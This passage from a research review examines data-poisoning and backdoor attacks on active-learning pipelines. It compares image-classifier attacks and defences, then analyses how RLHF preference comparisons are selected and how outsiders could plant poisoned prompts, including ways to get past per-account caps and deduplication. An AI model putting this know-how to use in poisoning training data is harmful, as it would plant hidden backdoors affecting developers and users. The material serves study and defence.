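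| Data and poisoned share of pool | Random | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence | All poison forced in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 16.4% | 43.7% | 30.0% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.5% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 21.7% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| SVHN, 0.5% | 64.6% | 93.0% | 77.3% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| SVHN, 1% | 84.4% | 94.0% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 94.3% |

Zhi and colleagues highlight their best result, 94%, but it is weak evidence about the effect of selection. It comes from SVHN with 1% of the pool poisoned, where the backdoor reached 84.4% even when the owner selected at random. The CIFAR-10 result of 48.2% against 16.4% is lower but shows the effect of the selection rule much more clearly. In that setting, the attack under entropy and least confidence did about as well as it would have with guaranteed selection, so the trigger was now the limit and a better way of raising uncertainty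 would hardly have helped.

A high selection rate doesn't help an attacker if the model doesn't learn from the selected items. This happened with the other trigger the experimenters tried, a small patch combined with a perturbation that makes the image harder to recognise. At a 1% poisoning rate on SVHN, entropy-based selection took 62% of the patched images in the first batch, but the attack's success rate stayed at 10%, about what one would expect from ten classes and no backdoor. It stayed there even when they forced all the poisoned images into training. On CIFAR-10 at 0.5%, the patch did slightly better, with a success rate of 25.0% under entropy-based selection against 10.8% under random selection.

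Two features of the experiment probably favoured the attacker. The pool contained only images that the classifier got wrong, so every honest label contradicted its prediction and made it learn new cues, including the trigger. The annotators were also simulated by a program that supplied the true label for every image. Zhi and colleagues describe the triggers as imperceptible, but nobody was asked to look for them. The backdoor did not show up in ordinary performance checks. Under entropy-based selection, the final classifier was right on 55.2% of the clean distorted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55.0% when the pool contained no poison.

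### Poisoning before and after selection

The outsiders in these attacks have to plant their images before the owner selects training data. Mendez measured this disadvantage by comparing them with a more powerful attacker who alters images in the queue after the selection. This attacker is certain that every poisoned image will be used for training, but needs access to the owner's data, perhaps as an employee of a labelling contractor.

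The comparison used a small network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In each of 15 cycles, the learner selected the 1,500 images about which it was least confident to be labeled. As triggers, Mendez used either a learned noise pattern or a slight warping of the whole image, at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Poisoning before selection gave a lower success rate in all twelve combinations. The difference was smallest for warped MNIST digits (98.6% against nearly 100%) and largest for warped CIFAR-10 images (51.0% against 89.3%), both at the 1% rate.

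For the early attack in this test, Mendez chose the images to poison at random and didn't optimise the triggers for uncertainty to get the images selected, so the result is a baseline for the other attacks. Mendez also seems to have changed the labels of the poisoned images to the target class in these runs, as the thesis's random method did elsewhere. An outsider can't change the labels.

Even so, the numbers of poisoned images don't fully explain the gap. The CIFAR-10 pool held 47,400 images, and the learner labelled 22,500 of them, nearly half. If the trigger had not affected selection, about 225 of the 474 images that the early attacker poisoned at the 1% rate would have entered the queue, the same number that the later attacker poisoned by altering 1% of the queue. Fewer of the early attacker's images may have entered, or they may have entered later. One possible reason is that a classifier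 that has begun to learn a trigger becomes confident about the images that carry it, and uncertainty sampling then passes over the remaining ones. Mendez doesn't report how many of the early attacker's images were selected, so this is a guess.

A separate experiment kept the labels correct and poisoned only those images in the queue that already belonged to the target class. Success then depended on how many such images the selector chose. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker aimed to alter 75 images per cycle. A class-balanced batch of 1,500 contains about 150 target-class images when there are ten classes, but only about 35 when there are 43. The small network's success rates for the two triggers were 91% and 92% on CIFAR-10, but only 22% and 44% on the traffic signs. On some combinations of network and dataset, the queue also contained fewer target-class images in later cycles. An outsider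 can get around this shortage by uploading their own images, but only if the selector chooses them.

Mendez also found that when the attacker could choose which images in the queue to alter, the backdoor worked best with those the classifier was most confident about. This seems to count against the idea of hiding poison among uncertain items. On CIFAR-10, with the small network and a 5% rate, success was 90% for the images the classifier was most confident about, 73% for random ones and 33% for those it was least confident about. Mendez suggests that the model learns and retains examples more firmly when it is confident about them.

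Another possible explanation is that the attacker changed the labels in this experiment. If an obvious picture of a frog is labelled "ship", only the trigger can account for the label, so the classifier learns the trigger quickly. The features of an obvious frog already explain an honest label of "frog", so the trigger teaches the classifier little. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, found the same for triggers on easily recognised birds. The advantage of confident images is therefore unlikely to carry over to an attacker who depends on honest annotators. Altering the most confident images also lowered the small network's accuracy on clean images by 9 percentage points, while altering the least confident lowered it by less than one.

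### Why queries worked and transfer failed

In practice, an outside attacker rarely has a copy of the victim's model. Zhi and colleagues therefore tested whether images optimised on one classifier would also be selected by classifiers with a different architecture or just a different random starting point. Both the selection rate and the success of the backdoor fell to about the level of random selection. Standard methods for making attacks transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, didn't help.

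The attackers' different sources of information may explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, whose black-box attacker saw only the victim's top label. That attacker tested every candidate pattern on the victim and adjusted the generator according to the labels it returned. In the transfer test, the attacker worked on a substitute model and hoped that the victim would be uncertain about the same images.

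That hope is less justified for uncertainty than for accuracy. Two classifiers can agree on the label of almost every image and still draw the boundary between classes in slightly different places. One classifier may score an image at 50% for each of two classes while the other places it well inside one of them. Zhi and colleagues found that the images with high entropy differed from model to model even when the models performed similarly. An attacker can solve this problem by querying the victim to find where its own boundary lies, and by submitting a large number of images to make up for the many that still miss it.

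Müller and Böttinger avoided the problem in a third way. Their attacker also lacked the finished classifier but had an exact copy of its frozen feature extractor. If two items have the same features, every classification head trained on those features classifies them the same way, wherever its boundaries lie. The attack therefore depends on the owner using the same extractor without retraining it, because a different extractor would probably map the poisoned items to different points.

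Retraining can also make the attacker's queries outdated. The black-box results give some reason to think the attack can still work, since it continued over 50 rounds of retraining and, on average, a few triggered images passed the threshold each round.

### Training, filtering and checking as defences

Robust training is the most direct countermeasure tried against these backdoors. The developer trains the classifier to give the same answer for an image and for every version of it altered by up to a small, chosen amount, so a faint trigger should not affect the prediction. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way. The attack's success rate fell to 15.5% with the usual trigger strength and 23.2% with a somewhat stronger one, compared with an average of 67.7% for ordinary classifiers. They expected the higher figure to rise by up to 10 percentage points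 with more retraining.

The protection weakens once the trigger is about as large as the alterations used in training, and training on larger alterations lowers accuracy. The classifier in this test was right on 90% of ordinary images, compared with 95% without robust training. Doubling the size of the alterations would have reduced its accuracy to 81%. On ImageNet, the published robust classifiers lost at least 20 points, which most owners wouldn't accept. Robust training also protects only against small changes to an input, and it's clear what counts as a small change for pixels but not for words.

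A developer might instead try to filter out suspicious items before anyone labels them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues think this conflicts with the purpose of active learning. Anomaly filters remove items that look unusual, which are often the same items the selector picks because the model can't yet handle them. A strict filter would therefore throw away the examples that make active learning worthwhile.

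The conflict is less severe for the collision attack, which gives hundreds of items almost identical features even though they show completely different things. Searching for such clusters would expose these items without removing many ordinary ones, though Müller and Böttinger didn't test this. A single faint trigger on otherwise normal photographs is much less obvious. Mendez tested no filter but recommends checking the early cycles most carefully, because success rates rose fastest in the first five to ten cycles of the experiments.

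Selecting for diversity is another option. Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021), in *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, group the unlabelled items into clusters and pick from each cluster the items that are farthest from anything already labelled. This rule should work well against a collision attack, because once one item at the collision point has a label, the rest are so close to it that they drop to the bottom of the ranking. An attacker could respond by spreading the poison over many points, and Zhi and colleagues suspect that attackers could find ways to exploit diversity rules too.

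Lin and colleagues add a check after each round. The developer keeps a protected test set, and if accuracy on it drops by more than a fixed amount, three independent annotators relabel the newest items. The developer discards any item on which the annotators disagree. The full method reached 89% accuracy with a third of the data when a malicious annotator always labelled aeroplanes as frogs, while a learner that selected items at random stayed at about 50%.

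The check is much less useful against clean-label poison. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on a clean test set, so it wouldn't cause the drop in accuracy that triggers relabelling. The collision attack does reduce accuracy and would trigger relabelling, but the three new annotators would confirm the original labels because those labels are correct.

### The attacks compared

In the following table, the selection rates for Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues are the estimates calculated above, and those for Zhi and colleagues cover the full labelling budget. "Success" is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's label.

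| Attack | Access needed | Queries to the victim | Selection rate of planted items | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, grey-box | Confidence scores and the selection rule | Up to about 520,000 | About 60% (ImageNet, one class) | Success above 90% on ImageNet |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, black-box | Top label only | Up to about 520,000 | About 0.6% per round on CIFAR-10, 3.9% on SVHN | Success of 67.7% on CIFAR-10, 48.1% on SVHN |
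| Müller and Böttinger | The public feature extractor, which the owner keeps frozen | None | 83% to 100% | Accuracy on STL-10 falls from 86.2% to 34.7% with a one-layer head |
| Zhi and colleagues | All parameters | None, but about 1,500 evaluations per image on a copy | 35.5% to 95.8%, depending on the scoring rule (CIFAR-10, 0.5% poisoned) | Success of 30.0% to 48.2%, against 16.4% under random selection |
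| Mendez, before selection | Items in the pool and, apparently, their labels | None | Not reported | Success of 51.0% to 98.6% at a 1% rate |
| Mendez, after selection with honest labels | Items already in the queue | None | 100% by design | Success of 21.6% to 95.1% at a 5% rate with the small network |

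## How preference comparisons are chosen for labelling

To get a comparison labelled, an attacker has to raise its score under the selection rule, and researchers have proposed very different rules. Some select near-ties, some select pairs on which several reward models disagree, and others select pairs with a large predicted reward gap, which would exclude near-ties. The rule therefore determines which poisoned comparisons could be selected for labelling. It is unclear whether any of these rules reliably beats random selection, and so whether developers have much reason to use one.

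### Scoring a comparison

The simplest score is the closeness of the predicted preference to 50%, which favours the pair with the smallest reward gap.

Other scores measure how much predictions disagree within an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained separately on the same kind of data. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses the score v(1 − v), where v is the share of models that rate the first response higher. This score is highest when the models split evenly. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) instead uses the variance of the probabilities that the models give to the first response.

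Expected information gain also uses an ensemble. It estimates how much a label would tell the developer about which of the models is right:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The entropy of the models' average prediction measures the total doubt about the label. The average of the models' individual entropies measures the doubt that would remain if the developer knew which model to trust. Subtracting the second from the first gives the doubt that comes from disagreement between the models. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) applied this formula to comparisons of machine-written summaries.

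Suppose three reward models score two pairs of responses, A and B. Their reward gaps are 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for pair A, and 2, −2 and 0 for pair B.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first response wins, by model | 52.5%, 50%, 47.5% | 88%, 12%, 50% |
| Average chance | 50% | 50% |
| Vote score, counting a tie as a vote for the second response | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.0004 | 0.097 |
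| Information gain | 0.0008 nats | 0.22 nats |

Entropy is measured here in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Both average predictions are 50%, so both have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693. For pair B, the individual entropies are 0.365, 0.365 and 0.693, which average 0.475. Subtracting this from 0.693 leaves 0.22. For pair A, all three individual entropies are close to 0.693, so the same subtraction leaves almost nothing.

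A selector based on closeness to 50% can't distinguish these comparisons. Neither can one that counts votes, because a vote for the first response counts the same whether the gap is 0.1 or 2. Variance and information gain both score pair B much higher.

### Ambiguity and model ignorance

All three models predict that people would split almost evenly on pair A. If they are right, the uncertainty comes from ambiguity. On pair B, one model predicts a clear win for the first response and another predicts a clear loss, so at least one of them must be wrong. This uncertainty comes from model ignorance, which labels would reduce.

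The two have different effects on training. Let p be the model's predicted chance that the first response wins, and p* the share of annotators who would choose it. Each label corrects the reward gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite result, so the average push upwards is

p*(1 − p) − (1 − p*)p = p* − p

When the reward model gives the first response a 50% chance of being preferred, the labels' pushes on the model cancel out if annotators split evenly, but average 0.4 towards the first response if 90% of annotators would choose it. An attacker therefore needs comparisons that the model treats as near-ties but on which most annotators would agree. A selector that could tell the model's ignorance from real ambiguity would save the developer money, but the ambiguous comparisons it discarded would be useless to the attacker anyway.

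An ensemble only imperfectly separates uncertainty due to missing training data from ambiguity in the comparison itself. Three models that have never seen a certain kind of question may all predict 50% for it, which makes the comparison look ambiguous even when it isn't. Models can also disagree about a pair on which people disagree. Their disagreement then reflects real uncertainty in the models, but the label is still unpredictable.

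### Scores based on features

Experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take, offers a way to estimate ignorance without an ensemble. It describes each comparison by a list of numbers, z, which records how the two responses differ in the language model's internal representation. The predicted reward gap is then a weighted sum of these numbers. If the developer has already labelled comparisons z₁, z₂ and so on, the uncertainty about the gap for a new comparison is proportional to

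√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H is the sum of pₛ(1 − pₛ) zₛ zₛᵀ over the labelled comparisons

Here pₛ is the predicted preference for labelled comparison s. The uncertainty is small if the two options differ in the same way in many labelled comparisons as in the new one, and large if they do so in few. A label adds more to H if pₛ was near 50%, where pₛ(1 − pₛ) reaches its maximum of 0.25.

There are two standard ways to use this. G-optimal design chooses labels to reduce the largest uncertainty about any comparison in the pool. D-optimal design shrinks the total volume of the set of weights that are still plausible. Zhao and Jun object that both consider only the width of the confidence interval around a reward gap and ignore where the interval lies. If the whole interval is above zero, the developer already knows which response wins, however wide it is. They propose this score instead:

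remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − size of the estimated reward gap

The score is positive only if the interval includes zero. These invented numbers show how it differs from the alternatives:

| | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair C | 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 |
| Pair D | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Pair E | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 |

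Selecting by closeness to 50% gives pair E, about which there is little left to learn. Selecting by width alone gives pair C, where the winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's score gives pair D.

They prove that the difference can be large. In their example, d comparisons have nothing in common, so labelling one gives no information about the others. The true gap is 1 for every comparison except one, where it is a small number ε. A G-optimal rule keeps labelling every comparison and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to find all the winners. Their rule stops labelling the easy ones and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

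The goal in this proof is to identify the better response in every comparison, including close ones. At a reward gap of 0.1, only 52.5% of annotators prefer the better response, and a developer may not want to spend half the budget on finding out which one it is. The theory also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features and that no comparison is an exact tie.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's public set of preference comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only a final layer on features from a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and labelled 50 comparisons at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection, selection by closeness to 50% or the standard designs. D-optimal selection did well early and then stopped improving, while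 selection by closeness to 50% lagged at first but nearly caught up.

The resulting reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, according to two larger reward models, although some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero. This setting favours feature-based methods because the features never change during training, so the uncertainty formula stays accurate. The formula may not stay accurate if a developer retrains the whole network.

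On artificial data, selecting the comparisons closest to 50% did much worse than every other rule. Zhao and Jun had made 40 of the 100 comparisons hard, with the two options differing in almost the same way in each. The rule selected those 40 for labelling, so the labels gave little information about the other 60.

### The first tests with human labels

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced selection by disagreement to this field in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained software to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They usually trained three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the 10% of pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

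Christiano and colleagues then tested whether selection by disagreement had helped by replacing it with random selection, using computer-generated labels. The results varied by task, and they wrote that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". They called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred one based on the expected value of the information a label provides. Gleave and Irving later counted an improvement from the rule in about three quarters of the tasks.

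The potential saving was also small, because the labels were cheap. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Text takes far longer to judge. Gleave and Irving assumed five minutes per comparison. At that rate, one person working full time would need four years to make 100,000 comparisons.

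They therefore tested whether the idea worked for language. They used TL;DR, a dataset from an earlier project in which people had compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the selector drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. The reward model had 417 million parameters. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

None of their three rules did significantly better than random selection. One used closeness to 50%, and another used the variance of the ensemble's predictions. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a random ensemble member and chose the item with the highest reward according to that member.

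Gleave and Irving suspect that selecting comparisons by closeness to 50% failed because of ambiguity. In many datasets, ambiguity is about the same for every item, so the items with the most total uncertainty also have the most epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data could reduce. With summaries, ambiguity varies greatly between comparisons and can mask epistemic uncertainty. Melo and colleagues report that annotators in such tasks typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

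The variance rule should have avoided this problem, so Gleave and Irving checked whether disagreement within the ensemble reflected ignorance. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew exactly how ambiguous each comparison was. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so when it predicted 70%, it was right about 70% of the time.

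The likely cause is that all the members started as copies of one pretrained language model. Only their final layers were given different random initializations, though each member was also trained on a different random half of the data. Models this similar may make the same mistakes, and disagreement between them cannot reveal an error they all share. Larger ensembles and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

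Gleave and Irving note that choosing only from existing comparisons may understate the value of active learning, since a developer could also generate new responses to make more informative pairs. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) took that approach. Melo and colleagues describe it as generating responses by double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models from the range of plausible ones and takes the best response according to each.

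### Duplicates in the queue

Melo and colleagues returned to TL;DR and offered a different explanation for the earlier failure. Developers usually have comparisons labelled in large batches, because labellers can work in parallel and retraining after every label would cost too much. But information gain scores each comparison separately, so if one scores highly, similar ones will too, and the batch fills with near-duplicates.

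Their experiment bears this out. When they selected by information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and the resulting reward model was no better on TL;DR than one trained on randomly selected comparisons. They then added a term for diversity:

score = information gain + β × diversity of the selected prompts

The diversity term is higher for prompts whose internal representations in the language model are far from those of prompts already selected. Selecting comparisons by this score required 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on TL;DR, measured by the probability that the model gave to the labels people had chosen. On comparisons of news summaries, which the model hadn't trained on, it required 68% fewer. With much larger language models, of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on TL;DR was still about a third.

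This is the strongest evidence here that active selection can reduce the number of human labels a language reward model needs. But it comes from one family of summarisation tasks, and Melo and colleagues didn't train a policy with the resulting reward models. Their pool also had many comparisons per prompt (about 93,000 for roughly 14,000 prompts), so active selection had an unusual amount of duplication to avoid.

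The diversity term would make it harder for one outsider to fill a batch with similar prompts. But it could also let in nonsensical prompts, which Melo and colleagues warn may score highly if they are scattered across the language model's representation.

### Selecting large gaps instead of near-ties

Other methods do the opposite of uncertainty sampling and select the comparisons with the largest predicted gap. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, developed such a rule for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy has an implicit reward instead:

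implicit reward of a response = τ × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the reference model)

A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. Muldrew and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt and labelled the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward. They reasoned that if the response with the lower implicit reward turns out to be the preferred one, the correction to the model is large.

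They tested the rule on film reviews and Reddit summaries, using language models with about 800 million parameters and GPT-4 as both annotator and judge. With 256 labels, the trained policy's film reviews beat the original model's 82% of the time, compared with 76% under random selection. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. The policy's summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time with 512 labels, compared with 56% under random selection. The rule made no difference in the first batch of 128 labels, as one would expect, since the model had not yet learned anything about the annotator's preferences.

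The size of the correction may not fully explain these gains. When the model is 95% confident in a prediction, the correction is 0.95 if it is wrong and 0.05 if it is right, compared with about 0.5 for a near-tie. Confident predictions therefore produce larger corrections on average only if more than half of them are wrong. Muldrew and colleagues found many confident errors among the selected pairs, so the error rate could be that high early in training.

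Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, applied a similar idea to whole prompts. They generated several responses to a prompt, used a reward model to predict the preference for every pair and calculated the variance of these predictions. Because each pair appears in both orders, the average prediction is always 50%, so the variance is just

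average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs of responses

The variance is near zero if all the responses to a prompt score about the same, as they might for "Are you an AI assistant?". It is high for a prompt such as "How to hack a computer?", where some responses refuse and others comply. Guo and colleagues proved that a prompt with low variance can produce only a small update in DPO. They also found that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, gave a better policy than training on all of them. They describe the dataset's labels as human, but an AI judge produced them.

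Melikidze and colleagues made the most direct comparison of near-ties with large gaps. Their pipeline chose one pair from 30 responses to each prompt. An AI judge supplied the labels, and they trained the policy with DPO. The table shows how much each selection rule improved a reward model's score on one benchmark and a policy's average score on four, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Pair selected for each prompt | Reward model | Policy |
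|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible preferences | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One response that could be the best and one that could be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

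InfoMax is the purest form of uncertainty sampling in this test. For the reward model, its lead over random selection was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For the policy, it did clearly worse than random selection. The two rules that favoured large quality gaps between responses did best on both measures. Double Thompson sampling selected good responses, but the two in a pair were often about equally good, so the labels carried little information. Melikidze and colleagues think comparing a clearly better response with a clearly worse one gives a less noisy signal.

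A developer who adopted one of these large-gap rules would exclude the near-ties that an uncertainty-based attack relies on. An attacker would instead need pairs that the reward model scores far apart but in the wrong order, so that the honest label contradicts the model's prediction. Such a label would be nearly twice as strong as one for a near-tie.

### Newer models and the case for random selection

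*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule like that of Muldrew and colleagues on newer language models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The rule first selected the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. The policy kept generating new responses as it trained. Reward models and language models labelled the pairs in place of human annotators.

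Random selection usually did as well or better. The win rates below are against the same policy before DPO, averaged over several runs.

| Task and judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, Beaver reward model | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
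| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

The Gemma result is the main exception. Some of these runs collapsed under random selection, and the policy's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of almost 10 percentage points, with a very large spread between runs. Active selection avoided the collapse. Win rates can hide this kind of failure. In one Gemma run, the policy ended up producing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

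Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per round of selection and training compared with 9. The extra time is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels, but it would matter little to a developer who pays people for several minutes of work per comparison, provided that the selection saved any labels.

Oh and colleagues conclude that modern language models already contain so much knowledge that almost any sample of their responses is informative enough. They tested only one selection rule, which favoured large gaps, so their evidence doesn't extend to uncertainty sampling in the usual sense. They also didn't test models above 7 billion parameters.

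### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the responses available for selection. Melikidze and colleagues chose between responses from 30 language models of very different quality, so a selection rule could easily pair a good response with a bad one. Oh and colleagues generated all the responses to a prompt with a single policy. These responses were probably more alike, and the pair with the largest gap may not have been much more informative than any other.

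The number of labels matters too. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, by which point the advantage of active selection on film reviews had shrunk from six percentage points to two. Oh and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each task. They also trained a small set of added parameters continuously, whereas Muldrew and colleagues retrained the whole model from its starting point after every batch.

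The studies also measured different outcomes. A reward model has to rank all kinds of responses, including pairs close in quality, but DPO only has to make good responses more likely than bad ones, so clear contrasts may be enough. This would explain why InfoMax matched random selection for reward models but did worse for policies. The successes of Zhao and Jun and of Melo and colleagues were both in predicting preferences.

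Finally, human labels are noisier than those of an AI judge. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge a pair twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. Ambiguity therefore does less harm in experiments with AI judges, so a rule that selects too many ambiguous pairs should perform better there than with people. Even so, pure uncertainty sampling brought little or no improvement in the test by Melikidze and colleagues.

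For a reward model trained on human labels, the evidence favours selecting comparisons by the model's ignorance combined with either diversity or the position of the confidence interval, over just selecting near-ties. Researchers are still developing selection by disagreement. *AERO* (2026), for example, uses it to decide when to request feedback during online training.

### How strongly the selectors filter

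The enrichment factor can't exceed 1/q, where q is the share of the pool that the developer labels. The designs of these experiments therefore cap how much an outsider could have gained from each selector. The limits in this table come from the numbers of candidates and labels in each design.

| Study | Share of candidates labelled | Highest possible enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 1 in 10 pairs of clips | 10 |
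| Gleave and Irving | 1 in 16 comparisons | 16 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, summaries | 128 in 2,048 prompts | 16 |
| Muldrew and colleagues, film reviews | 128 in 4,000 prompts | 31 |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 in 10 prompts | 10 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Every prompt | 1 |

Most of these limits are well below the factor of 89 that Zhi and colleagues reached in their first batch of images. Muldrew and colleagues also tried filtering prompts by how unpredictable the policy's responses were before generating the pairs. For film reviews, this version labelled 128 of 32,000 prompts, which raises the limit to 250.

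The last row of the table matters for an outside attacker who can write only prompts. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline labels one pair of responses for every prompt and uses uncertainty only to choose which responses to pair. Because every user's prompts are labelled at the same rate, the selector does not increase the attacker's share of the labels. Melikidze and colleagues list active selection of prompts as future work.

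### What developers do

Melikidze and colleagues describe how the developers of several open language models built their preference data, and none of these methods selected comparisons by uncertainty. The data for Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 came from pipelines that apply the same rule to every prompt. In UltraFeedback, the original version, a program picks four responses at random, an AI judge scores them, and the best one is paired with a random choice from the other three. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 needed no annotator, because they paired responses from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's response was better.

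These open models learned largely from AI-generated preferences, so they are weak evidence of how comparisons are chosen at companies that pay people to compare responses from a commercial chatbot. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, did send the most uncertain comparisons to paid contractors, but that was in a research project on games and robots, so it doesn't show that either company selects comparisons this way for its chatbots.

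A developer could also choose prompts by topic or difficulty. An outsider might exploit such a rule by writing about the right topic or asking hard questions, without having to bring two reward scores close together. If the developer samples prompts at random, an outsider gains no extra labels by making the reward model uncertain.

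## What an outsider can put into a comparison

A selector can pick an outsider's comparison only if the outsider's text is in the pool. Developers' own papers show that users' text does enter the pool. In the usual pipeline, however, the outsider writes only the prompt, which makes it much harder to plant something that honest labels will reinforce.

### How outside text reaches the pool

The best-documented route is through a product that people already use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model in the Playground, a web page where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that it might train on their data. For each prompt in the reward model's training set, OpenAI's own models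 wrote four to nine responses, and a contractor ranked them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), a more recent account from Meta, describes chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which users can create as well as talk to. Meta samples live conversations, and annotators rank alternative versions of the next response. Both the annotators and the reward model see the character's instructions and the conversation so far. An outsider can therefore supply much more than one question. The creator of a popular character writes text that accompanies every other user's conversation with it.

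Developers also use outside datasets. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, show how an attacker could get developers to adopt a poisoned one. They built training sets that planted a backdoor and also raised a model's score on a public benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use them. They tested ordinary fine-tuning with labels the attacker chose, but the same incentive could apply to preference datasets, since developers compare reward models on benchmarks too.

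Comparisons also come from public sites where a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two models and votes for the better one. The vote is the label, so an outsider supplies both the prompt and the label.

These routes give an outsider control over different parts of the comparison:

| Route | Prompt | Responses | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product conversations sent to paid annotators | Outsider | Developer's models | Annotators |
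| Votes in a chatbot or on a comparison site | Outsider | Models | Outsider |
| Outside dataset used with its labels | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| Outside dataset that the developer relabels | Outsider | Outsider | Annotators |

An outsider who supplies the label does not need to fool an honest annotator. Most research on poisoned preference data assumes the attacker has this control over labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists two commonly studied attacks, flipping existing labels and adding labeled comparisons. Clean-label poisoning matters when the developer's annotators choose the labels.

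### Safeguards before labelling

Ouyang and colleagues limited each user ID to 200 prompts. Their reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts, so one account could supply at most 0.6% of them. Supplying 1% would have taken two accounts, and 10% would have taken 17. A prompt gained no extra influence when a contractor ranked nine responses to it instead of four, because the training loss averages over all of that prompt's comparisons.

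Random sampling is a bigger obstacle than such a cap when a product has heavy traffic. Suppose users submit 10 million prompts and the developer labels 33,000 of them, chosen at random. To supply 1% of the labelled prompts, attackers would have to submit 1% of all the traffic, or 100,000 prompts. With a limit of 200 prompts per account, they would need 500 accounts. If a selector picked every poisoned prompt, they would need only 330 prompts, which two accounts could submit.

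Meta's published constraints cap each character's conversations at 3% of the sample but include no limit per user. That cap is five times the share one InstructGPT user could reach, although a popular character's share would include conversations with many different people.

Both companies remove near-duplicates. Ouyang and colleagues looked for prompts that share a long opening passage, which catches reused templates but not text that recurs later in the prompt. Nie and colleagues compare prompts by their representations in a language model and drop those that are close together. This second filter would stop an attacker from submitting one prompt in a thousand slightly different wordings. It would be less effective against a short trigger placed in a thousand prompts on different subjects, which is how the image attacks used their triggers.

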